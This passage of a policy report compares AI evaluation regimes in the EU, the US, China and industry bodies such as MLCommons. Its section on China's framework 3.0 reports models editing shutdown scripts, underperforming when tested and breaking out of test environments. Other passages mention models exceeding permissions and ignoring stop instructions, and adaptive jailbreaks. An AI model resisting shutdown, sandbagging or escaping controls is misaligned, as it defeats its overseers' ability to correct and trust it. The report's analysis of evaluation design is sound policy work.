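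OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, which goes further than the narrow reading of the Act. Signatories agree to assess risks throughout development and to continue developing a model only if its risks are acceptable. They also agree to use isolated environments to reduce the risk of a model copying itself to outside systems. But the Code is a voluntary way to comply with the Act and cannot extend the law by itself. The evaluations it requires during development can also be "lighter-touch" and don't have to meet the standards in Appendix 3. The full assessment is due before the model goes on the market.

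The timing of the most demanding tests therefore depends on the meaning of "market". If internal use counts, a developer that follows the Code would have to finish its full assessment, including any required outside evaluation, before its staff use a new model. If only public release counts, the developer could use the model internally for months with lighter tests, even though loss of control is one of the four risks and can occur before any customer has access.

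## The United States: public guidance and classified cyber tests

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's legal duty to evaluate frontier models, but its government is trying to standardise tests in two ways. NIST publishes draft guidance that anyone can read, criticise and use. Since June 2026, security and intelligence agencies have been working on a classified test of what AI models can do in cyberattacks, and few people outside government know how it works.

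### NIST's draft on automated benchmarks

The main public text is NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. NIST released it on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, but does not appear to have published a final version. It is voluntary guidance for technical staff at outside evaluators and at companies that build or use AI. NIST's testing centre wrote it before being renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

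The draft has three stages, and the International Network's guidance builds on it and repeats much of its advice. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) describes the first stage, in which evaluators define what they want to measure and why, and note whether each benchmark measures that ability or only a proxy for it. NIST considers benchmarks best for stable, structured tasks with answers a program can check, and less useful for subjective questions, changing situations and work that involves people. By this rule, benchmarks suit simulated break-ins but mostly don't suit tests of manipulation or help with laboratory work.

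In the second stage, evaluators design the protocol, run the test and look for bugs. NIST wants results that are comparable between models and relevant to real use, at a reasonable cost. These aims can conflict, since letting a model reason for longer may raise both its score and the cost of the test. Whether to allow internet access is an especially important choice. A model with access may look up the answers, but a test without it may understate the danger, because real attackers have the internet.

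The last stage is analysis. Evaluators should give confidence intervals or standard errors, consider publishing results for each question, and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers.

Researchers at Princeton University object in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that the draft concentrates on what a model can do and neglects how reliably it does it. They tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Two agents can both average 70% on 100 tasks if one always solves the same 70 and the other has an independent 70% chance of solving each task on each attempt. Over five runs, the first agent would solve 70 tasks every time, but the second would be expected to solve only about 17 every time (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). The researchers want evaluators to run each task several times as a basic requirement,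 whereas the draft treats the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

How much this matters depends on the harm. An assistant that fails to protect a password in one run out of five is a serious problem for its owner, while an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

A second objection is about which harms evaluators test for. The National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other organisations raised it in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). The alliance had tested whether language models steer home buyers to different areas by race, and it concluded that the highest-stakes decisions come in the first stage, when evaluators define what to measure. It wanted NIST to require discrimination testing for systems used in areas such as housing, lending and policing. NIST's draft would help someone who had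 already decided to test for discrimination, but it contains no instruction to do so.

NIST has since moved further towards customised tests. In August 2026 it published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a four-stage method for organisations to build assessments around their own goals. This should make the tests more relevant to each organisation but their results harder to compare.

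### Guidance on deliberate misuse

An older NIST draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as NIST AI 800-1, comes closer to a standard organised by harm. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, wrote it. It covers deliberate use of a model to cause harm, for example by developing weapons, attacking computer networks or making sexual images of children, but not accidents. One appendix applies the guidelines to chemical and biological misuse, and another to cyber misuse. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) invited comments on this second draft until March 2025.

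Developers should identify possible misuse, plan for it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, reduce it before release, watch for misuse afterwards and disclose what they have done. They should measure the marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what people could already do without it.

The institute acknowledged the limits of measurement. Most serious harms require a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them, so an attacker may still need a laboratory, materials or a way to deliver a weapon. The institute also warned that developers may lack the experts to run realistic tests, and that these tests may not confirm the results of cheap benchmarks, as Hong and colleagues later found.

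These are good reasons to start with a benchmark and then run a more demanding test, but the draft lets developers use whatever practices they think appropriate. The draft also relied partly on an executive order by President Biden that President Trump revoked the same month.

CAISSI has since helped to produce a public test for one type of harm. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with the centre. DualChem is meant to help government agencies judge the risk from AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

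### The executive order of June 2026

In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new testing agreements with three AI companies. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes this as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. A month later, President Trump gave the leading role in cyber testing to another part of the government.

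The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is dated 2 June 2026 and gave agencies 60 days for two tasks. The first was to develop a classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber abilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Three departments share this work:

- the Treasury
- the Department of War, through the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic spying and in protecting military networks
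- the Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency, CISA

They consult White House officials and the Commerce Department, through the head of NIST. The NSA's director makes the final determination on covered models.

The agencies' second task was to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", a limited release that may come before a public one. The developer can help choose these partners, who get the model early partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

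A May draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, while some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order's maximum of 30 days is about 21 working days, close to the 20 that the EU's Code of Practice suggests as a minimum for most outside evaluations. Under the American order, however, a developer can decline altogether.

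The order also states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Even if the NSA concluded that a model was extremely dangerous, the order would give it no power to stop the release. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* calls the arrangement an "early look", which seems accurate. When a model crosses the threshold, its developer is invited to share it, and the order requires no stronger safeguards.

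The threshold also depends only on cyber abilities. It would not cover a model that could help a novice make a dangerous biological virus but was poor at hacking.

### A framework that stayed private

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework had been ready by the deadline, but would not disclose its contents or say when companies would start using it, The Next Web reported. The order classifies the benchmarks. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the threshold is also classified, but the order does not classify the voluntary framework. A White House official told Axios that the framework being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast" it.

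The next day, officials went through the framework with several large technology companies in Washington. Forlini (2026) reported that only companies that might take part would learn the details. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) pointed out that this would leave other companies, researchers and US allies without that information. Some details leaked, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. Testing at that stage makes the results more relevant to the product customers will get, but it leaves developers less time to fix problems. It also does little about models that cause damage during development, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's had done in July.

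Later in August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but didn't name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). In early September, the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued federal agencies for information about the framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). CBS News confirmed that month that the White House had still not published the framework (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

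The government soon sent Protect Democracy 132 pages of records, but they revealed very little. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, describes the framework as secret regulation that decides which frontier models companies can release. That goes too far, given the clause against licensing. The law firm Ropes & Gray argues more carefully that voluntary schemes tend to become the expected standard once most of the industry joins, and that companies that stay out may then face informal pressure.

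### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control and audit that companies should set up for frontier models:

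1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also ensure that models don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
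4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all of this and receives reports from the other three.

The accord lists risks but, in Mascellino's account, specifies no tests or thresholds. The outside auditor assesses the company's controls rather than the model itself. An auditor could truthfully report that a company ran its biological test as planned, even if the test was poor. The EU's Code is more demanding on this point because it normally requires outsiders to test the model for each systemic risk.

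The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. These meetings could eventually produce common tests, but the companies would write the standards for their own products. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although it suggests governments might one day turn its measures into law. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

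### Who directs CAISSI

CAISSI could provide a check on the companies, since it tests their models and belongs to a standards agency, but its position has become less secure. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre.

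In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. The centre has no permanent leader, according to the AP's story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

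Critics worry that the White House could politicise the centre's decisions or soften its findings to please the technology industry. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because the centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models perform. Members of Congress began asking why in August. The DualChem test has been published, which gives outsiders some information, but it doesn't show what the government found when it tested a model.

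A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to White House decisions on AI. When the AP asked about CAISSI, the White House did not answer its specific questions, but said that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned a report on risks from his science advisers and would keep the United States in the lead.

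Some people think the move could bring the centre more influence and money, which would help given its small budget. Better coordination is also a reasonable aim when several agencies test the same models. Neither benefit resolves the concern about independence, but the government could largely do so by publishing the centre's findings again. Independence also matters to other countries, which would have little reason to accept an American test result if they suspected that officials had changed it for political reasons.

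### What secrecy protects and what it costs

The NIST draft and the classified process differ in who can see them and in how many of the six layers of agreement they settle.

| Layer | NIST AI 800-2 draft | Classified cyber process |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Evaluator's choice | Cyberattack |
| Risk model | Evaluator's choice | Not public |
| Type of test | Automated benchmark | Benchmark |
| Protocol | Principles, with most settings left open | Classified |
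| Threshold | None | Classified |
| Report | Uncertainty and limits, ideally with results for each question | Shared with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |

The classified process is probably the more complete standard, because two NSA teams could presumably run the same test on the same model and compare the results with the same threshold. But anyone can use the NIST draft, as the International Network did.

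There are good security reasons to hide at least part of a cyber test. As with the EU's private tools, secrecy keeps developers from training on the questions. Realistic tasks might include unpatched software flaws or attack methods that intelligence agencies have learned about secretly. A published threshold might also tempt a developer to make its model underperform just enough to stay below it. Well before the order, NIST's misuse draft had suggested that government agencies study some sensitive risks in classified settings.

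These arguments are strongest for the test questions. They are weaker for the threshold, which the government could describe in general terms, for example as the ability to break into a well-defended company's network without human help. They hardly apply to the voluntary framework, which covers matters such as access and confidentiality. The order doesn't classify that framework.

Secrecy creates practical problems for developers. Ropes & Gray notes that they may not know in advance whether a model will meet the criteria. A developer can ask the government whether its model is covered. But if the NSA's score is much higher than the developer's own, the developer may not learn whether the token budget explains the difference, or which change to the model would matter.

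Outside experts also cannot correct a classified test. When NIST invited public comments on its draft, it received two substantial criticisms from people with their own test data. The agencies did not have to invite public comments on the classified benchmarks. A mistake like the wrong file name in the International Network's joint cyber exercise could go uncorrected for much longer in a test that few people can inspect. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs based on trust in institutions rather than verifiable evidence.

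Foreign developers have a further problem, because they would have to give an unreleased model to an American spy agency. Ropes & Gray warns that this could raise security concerns in their own countries and drive American and foreign AI industries apart. The NSA is also a less neutral tester than a standards agency, because it could itself use a model that is good at hacking.

Other governments can't adopt the test, check its results or find out whether their own thresholds are stricter. The United States could share it privately with close allies, but it is unclear whether any foreign government will count as a trusted partner. Even if some do, most countries will probably have to choose between trusting an American verdict and running their own tests.

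NIST already runs one programme that keeps its test questions secret but not everything else. In July 2026 it launched AITE, which tests models on data that their developers haven't seen and will begin with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The NSA could run a cyber test in a similar way, keeping its tasks classified but publishing the type of attacker it had in mind, the tools and token budget it allowed, its scoring rule and a general description of the threshold. An ally could then write its own secret tasks to the same specification, and the two governments could compare their results on the same models.

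## China: test questions and pass rates fixed by risk category

China publishes the kind of detail that the United States either classifies or leaves to the evaluator. Its standard for chatbots and other generative AI services lists 31 risks, sets a minimum number of test questions for each, and specifies what share of the answers must be acceptable. But the standard mainly covers harmful content, including political content, and has no test of whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a network.

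The first version was TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then issued a longer version, also titled *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), as national standard GB/T 45654-2025. It took effect on 1 November 2025, and its main numbers are the same as in the first version. Some of the companies subject to the tests, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, helped draft the national standard, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

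### Thirty-one risks in five groups

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subverting state power, separatism, harming the national image, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
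| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, defamation, invading privacy | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or unhelpful answers in fields such as medicine and finance | 20 |

Each company writes its own bank of at least 2,000 questions and updates it at least once a month. The minimums for the 31 risks add up to 1,130 questions (17 × 50 + 14 × 20), so the company can choose the subjects of the other 870. Under the national standard, the bank must also cover every language the service supports, and images, audio and video if the service produces them. Language coverage matters because jailbreaks worked far more often in Japanese than in English in the International Network's joint tests.

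At least 400 of the questions concern the first group. Some of its risks, such as promoting terrorism or ethnic hatred, would appear on many countries' lists. Others are specific to China's political system, and an answer that criticised the government could count as a failure for harming the national image. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) concludes that China's generative AI standards reflect its leaders' worries about content the Communist Party finds objectionable.

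### How many failures a model can have

To test a model, the company draws at least 1,000 questions at random from its bank and has people check the answers. An answer passes if it contains none of the 31 risks, and at least 90% of the answers must pass. The company also uses keywords and classifiers to automatically check the answers to at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and the same 90% rule applies.

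The rule is less lenient than it sounds because it applies to the model's original output, before any filter removes or changes it. Customers should therefore see fewer bad answers than appear in the test. The human check is also valuable because AI graders missed many unacceptable answers in the Network's joint tests.

A bigger weakness is that the 90% pass rate applies to all the risks together. Suppose a bank has exactly 2,000 questions, including the minimum of 20 for each of the seven risks to other people's rights. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 70 questions from that group. A model could fail all of them, including every privacy question, and still pass with about 30 more failures on other risks.

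A model could also do well on this test by refusing to answer anything. To prevent that, the company builds two more banks of at least 500 questions each and draws at least 300 from each:

- Questions the model should refuse cover the 17 risks in the first two groups. It must refuse at least 95%, so in a sample of 300 it can answer no more than 15.
- Questions the model should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, as well as gender, age and health. It can refuse at most 5%, which is again 15 out of 300.

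Separating the two kinds of mistake makes the result easier to interpret than the single pass rate in the Network's agent tests. But the second bank only shows that a model will discuss a subject, so a model that answered every question about Chinese history with the official account would pass.

The standard also requires tests of the training data, for which the EU's Code and the American guidance set no pass mark. People must check at least 4,000 items, of which at least 96% must be acceptable. Software must check at least 10% of the data, with a pass mark of 98%. A company may not use a source if more than 5% of the sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy", a category based on the first four groups of risks.

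Two companies' results are still hard to compare, because each company writes its own questions. A score of 92% on easy questions could be worse than 85% on hard ones.

The national standard also suggests that companies use a bank of test questions to improve the model and then test it again. The International Network recommends keeping separate questions for the final assessment, but the standard does not require this. A company could therefore train its model to pass its own test, although the monthly updates make this somewhat harder.

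### From the test to registration

Companies need the tests to register their services. Article 17 of China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, issued in July 2023, requires a security assessment. The 2024 document provides a clear standard for that assessment, according to SESEC (2024), a European project that follows Chinese standardisation. The national standard is also meant to support registration, mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people.

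Under the 2024 document, a company can carry out the assessment itself or hire an outside assessor. The company submits a report when it registers, recording whether it meets each provision, with evidence. If the company did the assessment itself, its legal representative, the manager responsible for the assessment and the person responsible for legal compliance must sign the report, though one person can sometimes sign in two roles. The company should have a procedure for repeating the assessment after important updates to the model.

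The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, so the legal force comes from the Interim Measures. The EU similarly pairs a binding law, the AI Act, with a voluntary Code of Practice, but companies in China know the pass mark in advance.

The two versions differ in strictness. Under the 2024 document, a company could report that it only partly met the requirements and explain what it had done instead. The national standard allows only two results for each item, compliant or non-compliant. The 2024 document required limits on refusals and recommended sizes for the question banks. The national standard moves both to an appendix "for reference" but keeps the 90% rule in its main text.

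CSET doubts that companies will follow the standards closely while they are rushing to develop new models, and notes that the standards body has become less transparent. Wang Zhiwei of the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre said in September 2026 that China still needed regular professional tests for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on China National Radio's website (央广网), also quotes a government researcher who described a system of self-assessment, outside verification and spot checks by regulators. Spot checks with the regulator's own questions would address the problem of companies writing easy tests.

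### Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

None of the 31 risks is specifically about CBRN weapons, cyberattack or loss of control. A question about making nerve gas might fit under terrorism, national security or "other content prohibited by laws", but a company could write all its test questions for those categories without including one. The cybersecurity requirements mostly protect the model from attackers and do not measure how well it could carry out attacks itself.

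The 2024 document did tell companies to pay attention to AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. But it set no tests for these dangers, and the national standard leaves the instruction out.

China has since dealt with these risks in a separate series of guidance documents. TC260 published its first AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024. The second version, published in 2025, refined the risk classes and added graded levels, according to CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework* (2025). The committee released the third on 14 September 2026.

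TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) gives much more weight to loss of control than the standard for generative AI services does. It describes models that changed a shutdown script so they could keep working, or deliberately performed worse when they detected a test. It also mentions models that broke out of a test environment and entered real outside systems to improve their scores, as OpenAI's models had done in July. The framework treats cyberattacks that an agent starts on its own while pursuing a legitimate task as a separate risk. It calls for research towards agreed rules on catastrophic risks.

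The framework is not binding, but companies may find it hard to ignore. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that regulators could measure companies against it, according to 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

### Institutions for frontier safety

In July 2025, a group led by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) presented voluntary safety commitments for companies at a Shanghai meeting hosted by CnAISDA, a network of Chinese research institutions. The commitments added frontier risks and international cooperation to an industry pledge from 2024. IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025) reports that CAICT planned to follow up with disclosure and testing, which could give the commitments practical effect.

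The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) runs its own tests of agents. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) reports that some models in these tests exceeded their permissions or ignored instructions to stop. The report is for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China, and Zeng heads Beijing-AISI's contribution to it. The other contributors include CAICT, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei, as well as the British Standards Institution and SaferAI, a member of the group developing CBRN tests for the EU.

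Qiao and colleagues recommend testing before deployment, against thresholds set in advance, for dangerous capabilities that could cause widespread damage that is hard to reverse. They also want countries to coordinate their evaluations so that the evidence is comparable and others can review it. These recommendations are close to the International Network's aims, which suggests that Chinese and Western specialists agree on a good deal. But the report doesn't represent any government's position or propose a protocol.

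At a London meeting in April 2026, scientists from both sides, including Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell, also agreed that AI-driven cyberattacks and biological misuse are urgent dangers and called for cooperation against them. They warned that within a year, groups with limited technical skill could acquire some of the cyberattack methods that states use, according to 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

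### China's own international organisation

The Chinese government supports international coordination, but it has put much of its effort into an organisation of its own. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with its headquarters there. The agreement aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). President Xi Jinping presented the organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South.

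The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Serbia. Ten are African and 12 are Asian, but India is not among them, according to the Washington Examiner commentary *China’s AI strength is growing as America stunts our own*, which cites Reuters. The United States did not join either.

WAICO is outside the UN system (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026), although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. He called for affordable computing, wider training and mutually recognised standards that would cover model testing (Caixin Global, *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations*, 2026). TC260's new framework names WAICO as a platform for aligning countries' rules and technical standards.

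WAICO does not appear to have published any tests. Veronika Blablová, a researcher quoted in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, thinks it may be a mistake to see WAICO mainly as a body that sets norms, since standards are only one of its pillars and China emphasises development and access to AI. Xi's pledge of 5,000 training places over five years fits that reading. A country with few AI specialists may benefit more from training than from a test protocol it cannot run. Kenya's limited role in the Network's exercises illustrates this problem.

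Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that China's bid for leadership would attract little support without its impressive models. Moonshot released Kimi K3 just before the Shanghai conference. If many countries build their services on Chinese models, they will have a practical reason to care about Chinese tests, whatever they think of WAICO.

### Two diplomatic tracks

China prefers to work through the UN, the BRICS group of emerging economies and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, according to The Next Web (2026). The United States and its allies mostly work through other groups, such as the International Network, which has no Chinese member, and the G7, which has discussed a framework for "trusted partners". The divide between the two countries is widening, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Brookings, 2026), a briefing written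 for a policy dialogue in July. China is also absent from the declarations of autumn 2026.

The Chinese and US governments still talk. When their leaders met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). A month later, The Next Web reported that few details had emerged. In September, ministers from the G20, including China's, issued a joint statement on emerging technologies. According to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), they agreed on subjects such as workforce development and policies that favour innovation, which are much easier to agree on than a test for dangerous models.

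Cyberattack and biological misuse would be the natural subjects for shared tests, because the US and Chinese governments both want to prevent them and neither test depends on political values. But governments also have the most to hide in these areas. The NSA is unlikely to show China its classified cyber tasks, so the two countries would probably have to start by agreeing on something less sensitive, such as how to describe an attacker or report a token budget.

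### What other countries could adopt

The national standard lists risks and sets out the testing procedure in separate appendices, so another country could easily borrow one without the other. It could write its own list and keep the minimum number of questions per risk, random sampling, monthly updates, checks by both people and software, and paired tests for refusals. It would do well to add a pass mark for each risk and a set of secret questions that every company had to answer.

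Much of the list would be acceptable elsewhere. Many legal systems protect privacy, trade secrets and intellectual property, and provide remedies for defamation. China already has the compulsory discrimination tests that the National Fair Housing Alliance wanted from NIST, but its method would miss some discrimination. If a model steered home buyers to different areas by race, each answer might look harmless, and the pattern would appear only when someone compared the answers.

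Democracies could hardly adopt the risk categories meant to protect the socialist system or the national image. The accuracy requirement is also a problem, because it measures answers partly against "mainstream perception", so an unpopular but correct answer could count as an error. Even the bank of questions that a model should answer reflects Chinese priorities, since one of its required subjects is "heroic martyrs".

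The procedure is also a poor model for testing catastrophic risks. A 10% failure rate may be tolerable for offensive remarks that a filter will catch, but not for working instructions for a biological weapon. Fifty questions are too few, because even a model that gave no dangerous answers to 50 independent questions could have a true failure rate of almost 6%, at the 95% confidence level.

Foreign regulators would have trouble using a pass on the Chinese test, even for the harms they care about, because the overall score combines answers about separatism with answers about privacy. If companies published separate results for each risk, regulators could ignore the political questions, but they would still need to see some of the others to judge how hard the test was.

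## Standards written by industry groups and formal standards organisations

The industry consortium MLCommons asks every chatbot the same secret questions in its AILuminate benchmark, whereas companies write their own questions for the Chinese test. MLCommons didn't have to wait for governments to agree. The International Network used MLCommons prompts in its joint tests.

### Twelve hazards and 24,000 prompts

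MLCommons is a nonprofit that grew out of a project to measure the speed of AI systems. Its board includes people from universities and from small and large companies. Anyone could join the working group that designed AILuminate, and its members chose the hazards by consensus. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) describe the first full version in *AILuminate*.

| Group | Hazards | Example of a rule |
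|---|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons | A chatbot may describe nerve gas but not help someone make it |
| Non-physical | Intellectual property, defamation, non-violent crimes, hate, privacy | It may give public facts about a person but not their bank details |
| Contextual | Sexual content, specialised advice on elections, finance, health and law | Advice is acceptable if it comes with a disclaimer |

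Of the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice specifies, only CBRN has its own category here. Hacking is one item under non-violent crimes, alongside fraud, arson and drug offences, so a chatbot gets no separate grade for cyberattacks. The rule on advice is lenient because graders check for a disclaimer but not for accuracy. A wrong answer about a drug dose can pass if it includes a recommendation to see a doctor.

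Three suppliers wrote most of the prompts. MLCommons divided them at random into a practice set and an official set, each with 12,000 prompts, 1,000 per hazard. It published a tenth of the practice set and gives developers the rest on request. The official set is secret, and MLCommons has reserve prompts to replace any that developers may have trained on. Some prompts imitate a user who asks outright for something harmful, while others imitate a user who knows a little about AI safety and, for example, claims to be a researcher.

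Several language models grade the answers together. MLCommons won't disclose which models it uses or how it combines their verdicts. A developer who knew could filter its chatbot's answers with the same graders and get a perfect score, even if the chatbot weren't perfectly safe. MLCommons tuned the graders to miss as few unacceptable answers as possible, so they wrongly flag many acceptable ones. The grader in the International Network's multilingual test instead tended to miss unacceptable answers.

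### From unsafe answers to a grade

A system's score is the percentage of its answers that break the rules. MLCommons divides this by the score of a reference system:

relative score = system's score ÷ reference score

MLCommons bases the reference score on the two best-scoring models that are fairly open and have fewer than 15 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It uses the worse of their two scores.

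Suppose the reference system gives unacceptable answers to 2% of the 12,000 official prompts, or 240. The grades would then work as follows:

| Grade | Rule | Unacceptable answers out of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Score of at most 0.1% | 0–12 |
| Very Good | Relative score of at most 0.5 | 13–120 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 | 121–359 |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 | 360–719 |
| Poor | 3 or more | 720 or more |

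A chatbot with 150 unacceptable answers scores 1.25%. Its relative score is 1.25 ÷ 2 = 0.625, so it gets a "Good".

That grade can fall even if the chatbot doesn't change. If better small models appear and the reference score drops to 0.8%, the relative score becomes 1.25 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 1.56, which is "Fair". MLCommons wants expectations to rise in this way, and developers who advertise results from a retired version of the benchmark must label them obsolete. Because the grade is relative, "Good" means about as safe as the best small open models of the time, which may not be safe enough for a particular use.

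MLCommons also grades each hazard separately, which can reveal failures that China's single pass rate could hide. If all 150 unacceptable answers were about weapons, the chatbot would have failed 15% of the 1,000 weapons prompts. With a reference score of 2% for weapons, its relative score would be 7.5 and its weapons grade "Poor", even though its overall grade was "Good".

The top grade for a single hazard is less certain. Ghosh and colleagues give the limit on unacceptable answers as "at most 0.1%" in one place and "less than 0.1%" in another. A chatbot that gave one unacceptable answer to 1,000 prompts would meet only the first limit. Even a chatbot that gave none could have a true failure rate as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level.

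Grading errors add more uncertainty, and the margin of error can span more than one grade. Using the same graders for the chatbot and the reference system cancels only part of the bias from false alarms, though MLCommons expects it to cancel much of it. The remaining bias pushes the ratio of the two scores towards 1. Suppose 0.5% of a chatbot's answers and 2% of the reference system's are unacceptable, and the graders also wrongly reject 2% of acceptable answers. The measured scores would be about 2.5% and 4%, raising the ratio from 0.25 to 0.63. The chatbot's grade would fall from "Very Good" to "Good", so this error is most unfair to the safest systems.

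### Attackers and other languages

Several frontier models have been rated "Good" or "Very Good", but all the models tested did worse against jailbreaks, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The main benchmark doesn't use expert attackers, and each test is a single question and answer. In a study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval adapted its prompts to a model's responses and raised their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Techniques that worked on one model often failed on another, so a fixed list of attacks may be a much harder test for some models than for others. MLCommons has since drafted a separate jailbreak benchmark, which measures how much less safe a system becomes under attack.

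AILuminate also measures whether a chatbot gives harmful responses, but not how useful those responses would be to someone trying to cause harm. A chatbot graded "Poor" for weapons often fails to refuse requests, but its instructions might not work. Testers still need uplift studies to find out whether they do.

The first version of the MLCommons benchmark was only in English. By November 2025 MLCommons had added French and was working on Chinese and Hindi. Translation alone would not make the benchmark international, because its rules were written to fit American cultural norms, with no public comment period. For Hindi, the Indian organisation Tattle Civic Tech worked with social workers, psychologists and journalists to write 2,000 new prompts on hate and sex-related crimes. The main prompt suppliers had relied on machine translation and a lay understanding of Indian culture.

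### How ISO and the IEC make a standard

The joint AI committee of ISO and the IEC, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, is slower than MLCommons but represents far more countries. Its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 49 voting members, more than 800 experts, 40 published documents and 61 active projects. Chinese and American representatives take part. MLCommons, the European Commission and the OECD have liaison status, which gives them access to the committee's documents, according to ISO.

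A full international standard usually goes through these steps:

1. Members vote on a proposal for about three months. A majority must approve it, and at least five must nominate experts to work on it.
2. A working group writes a draft.
3. The committee's members comment on the draft and try to reach consensus.
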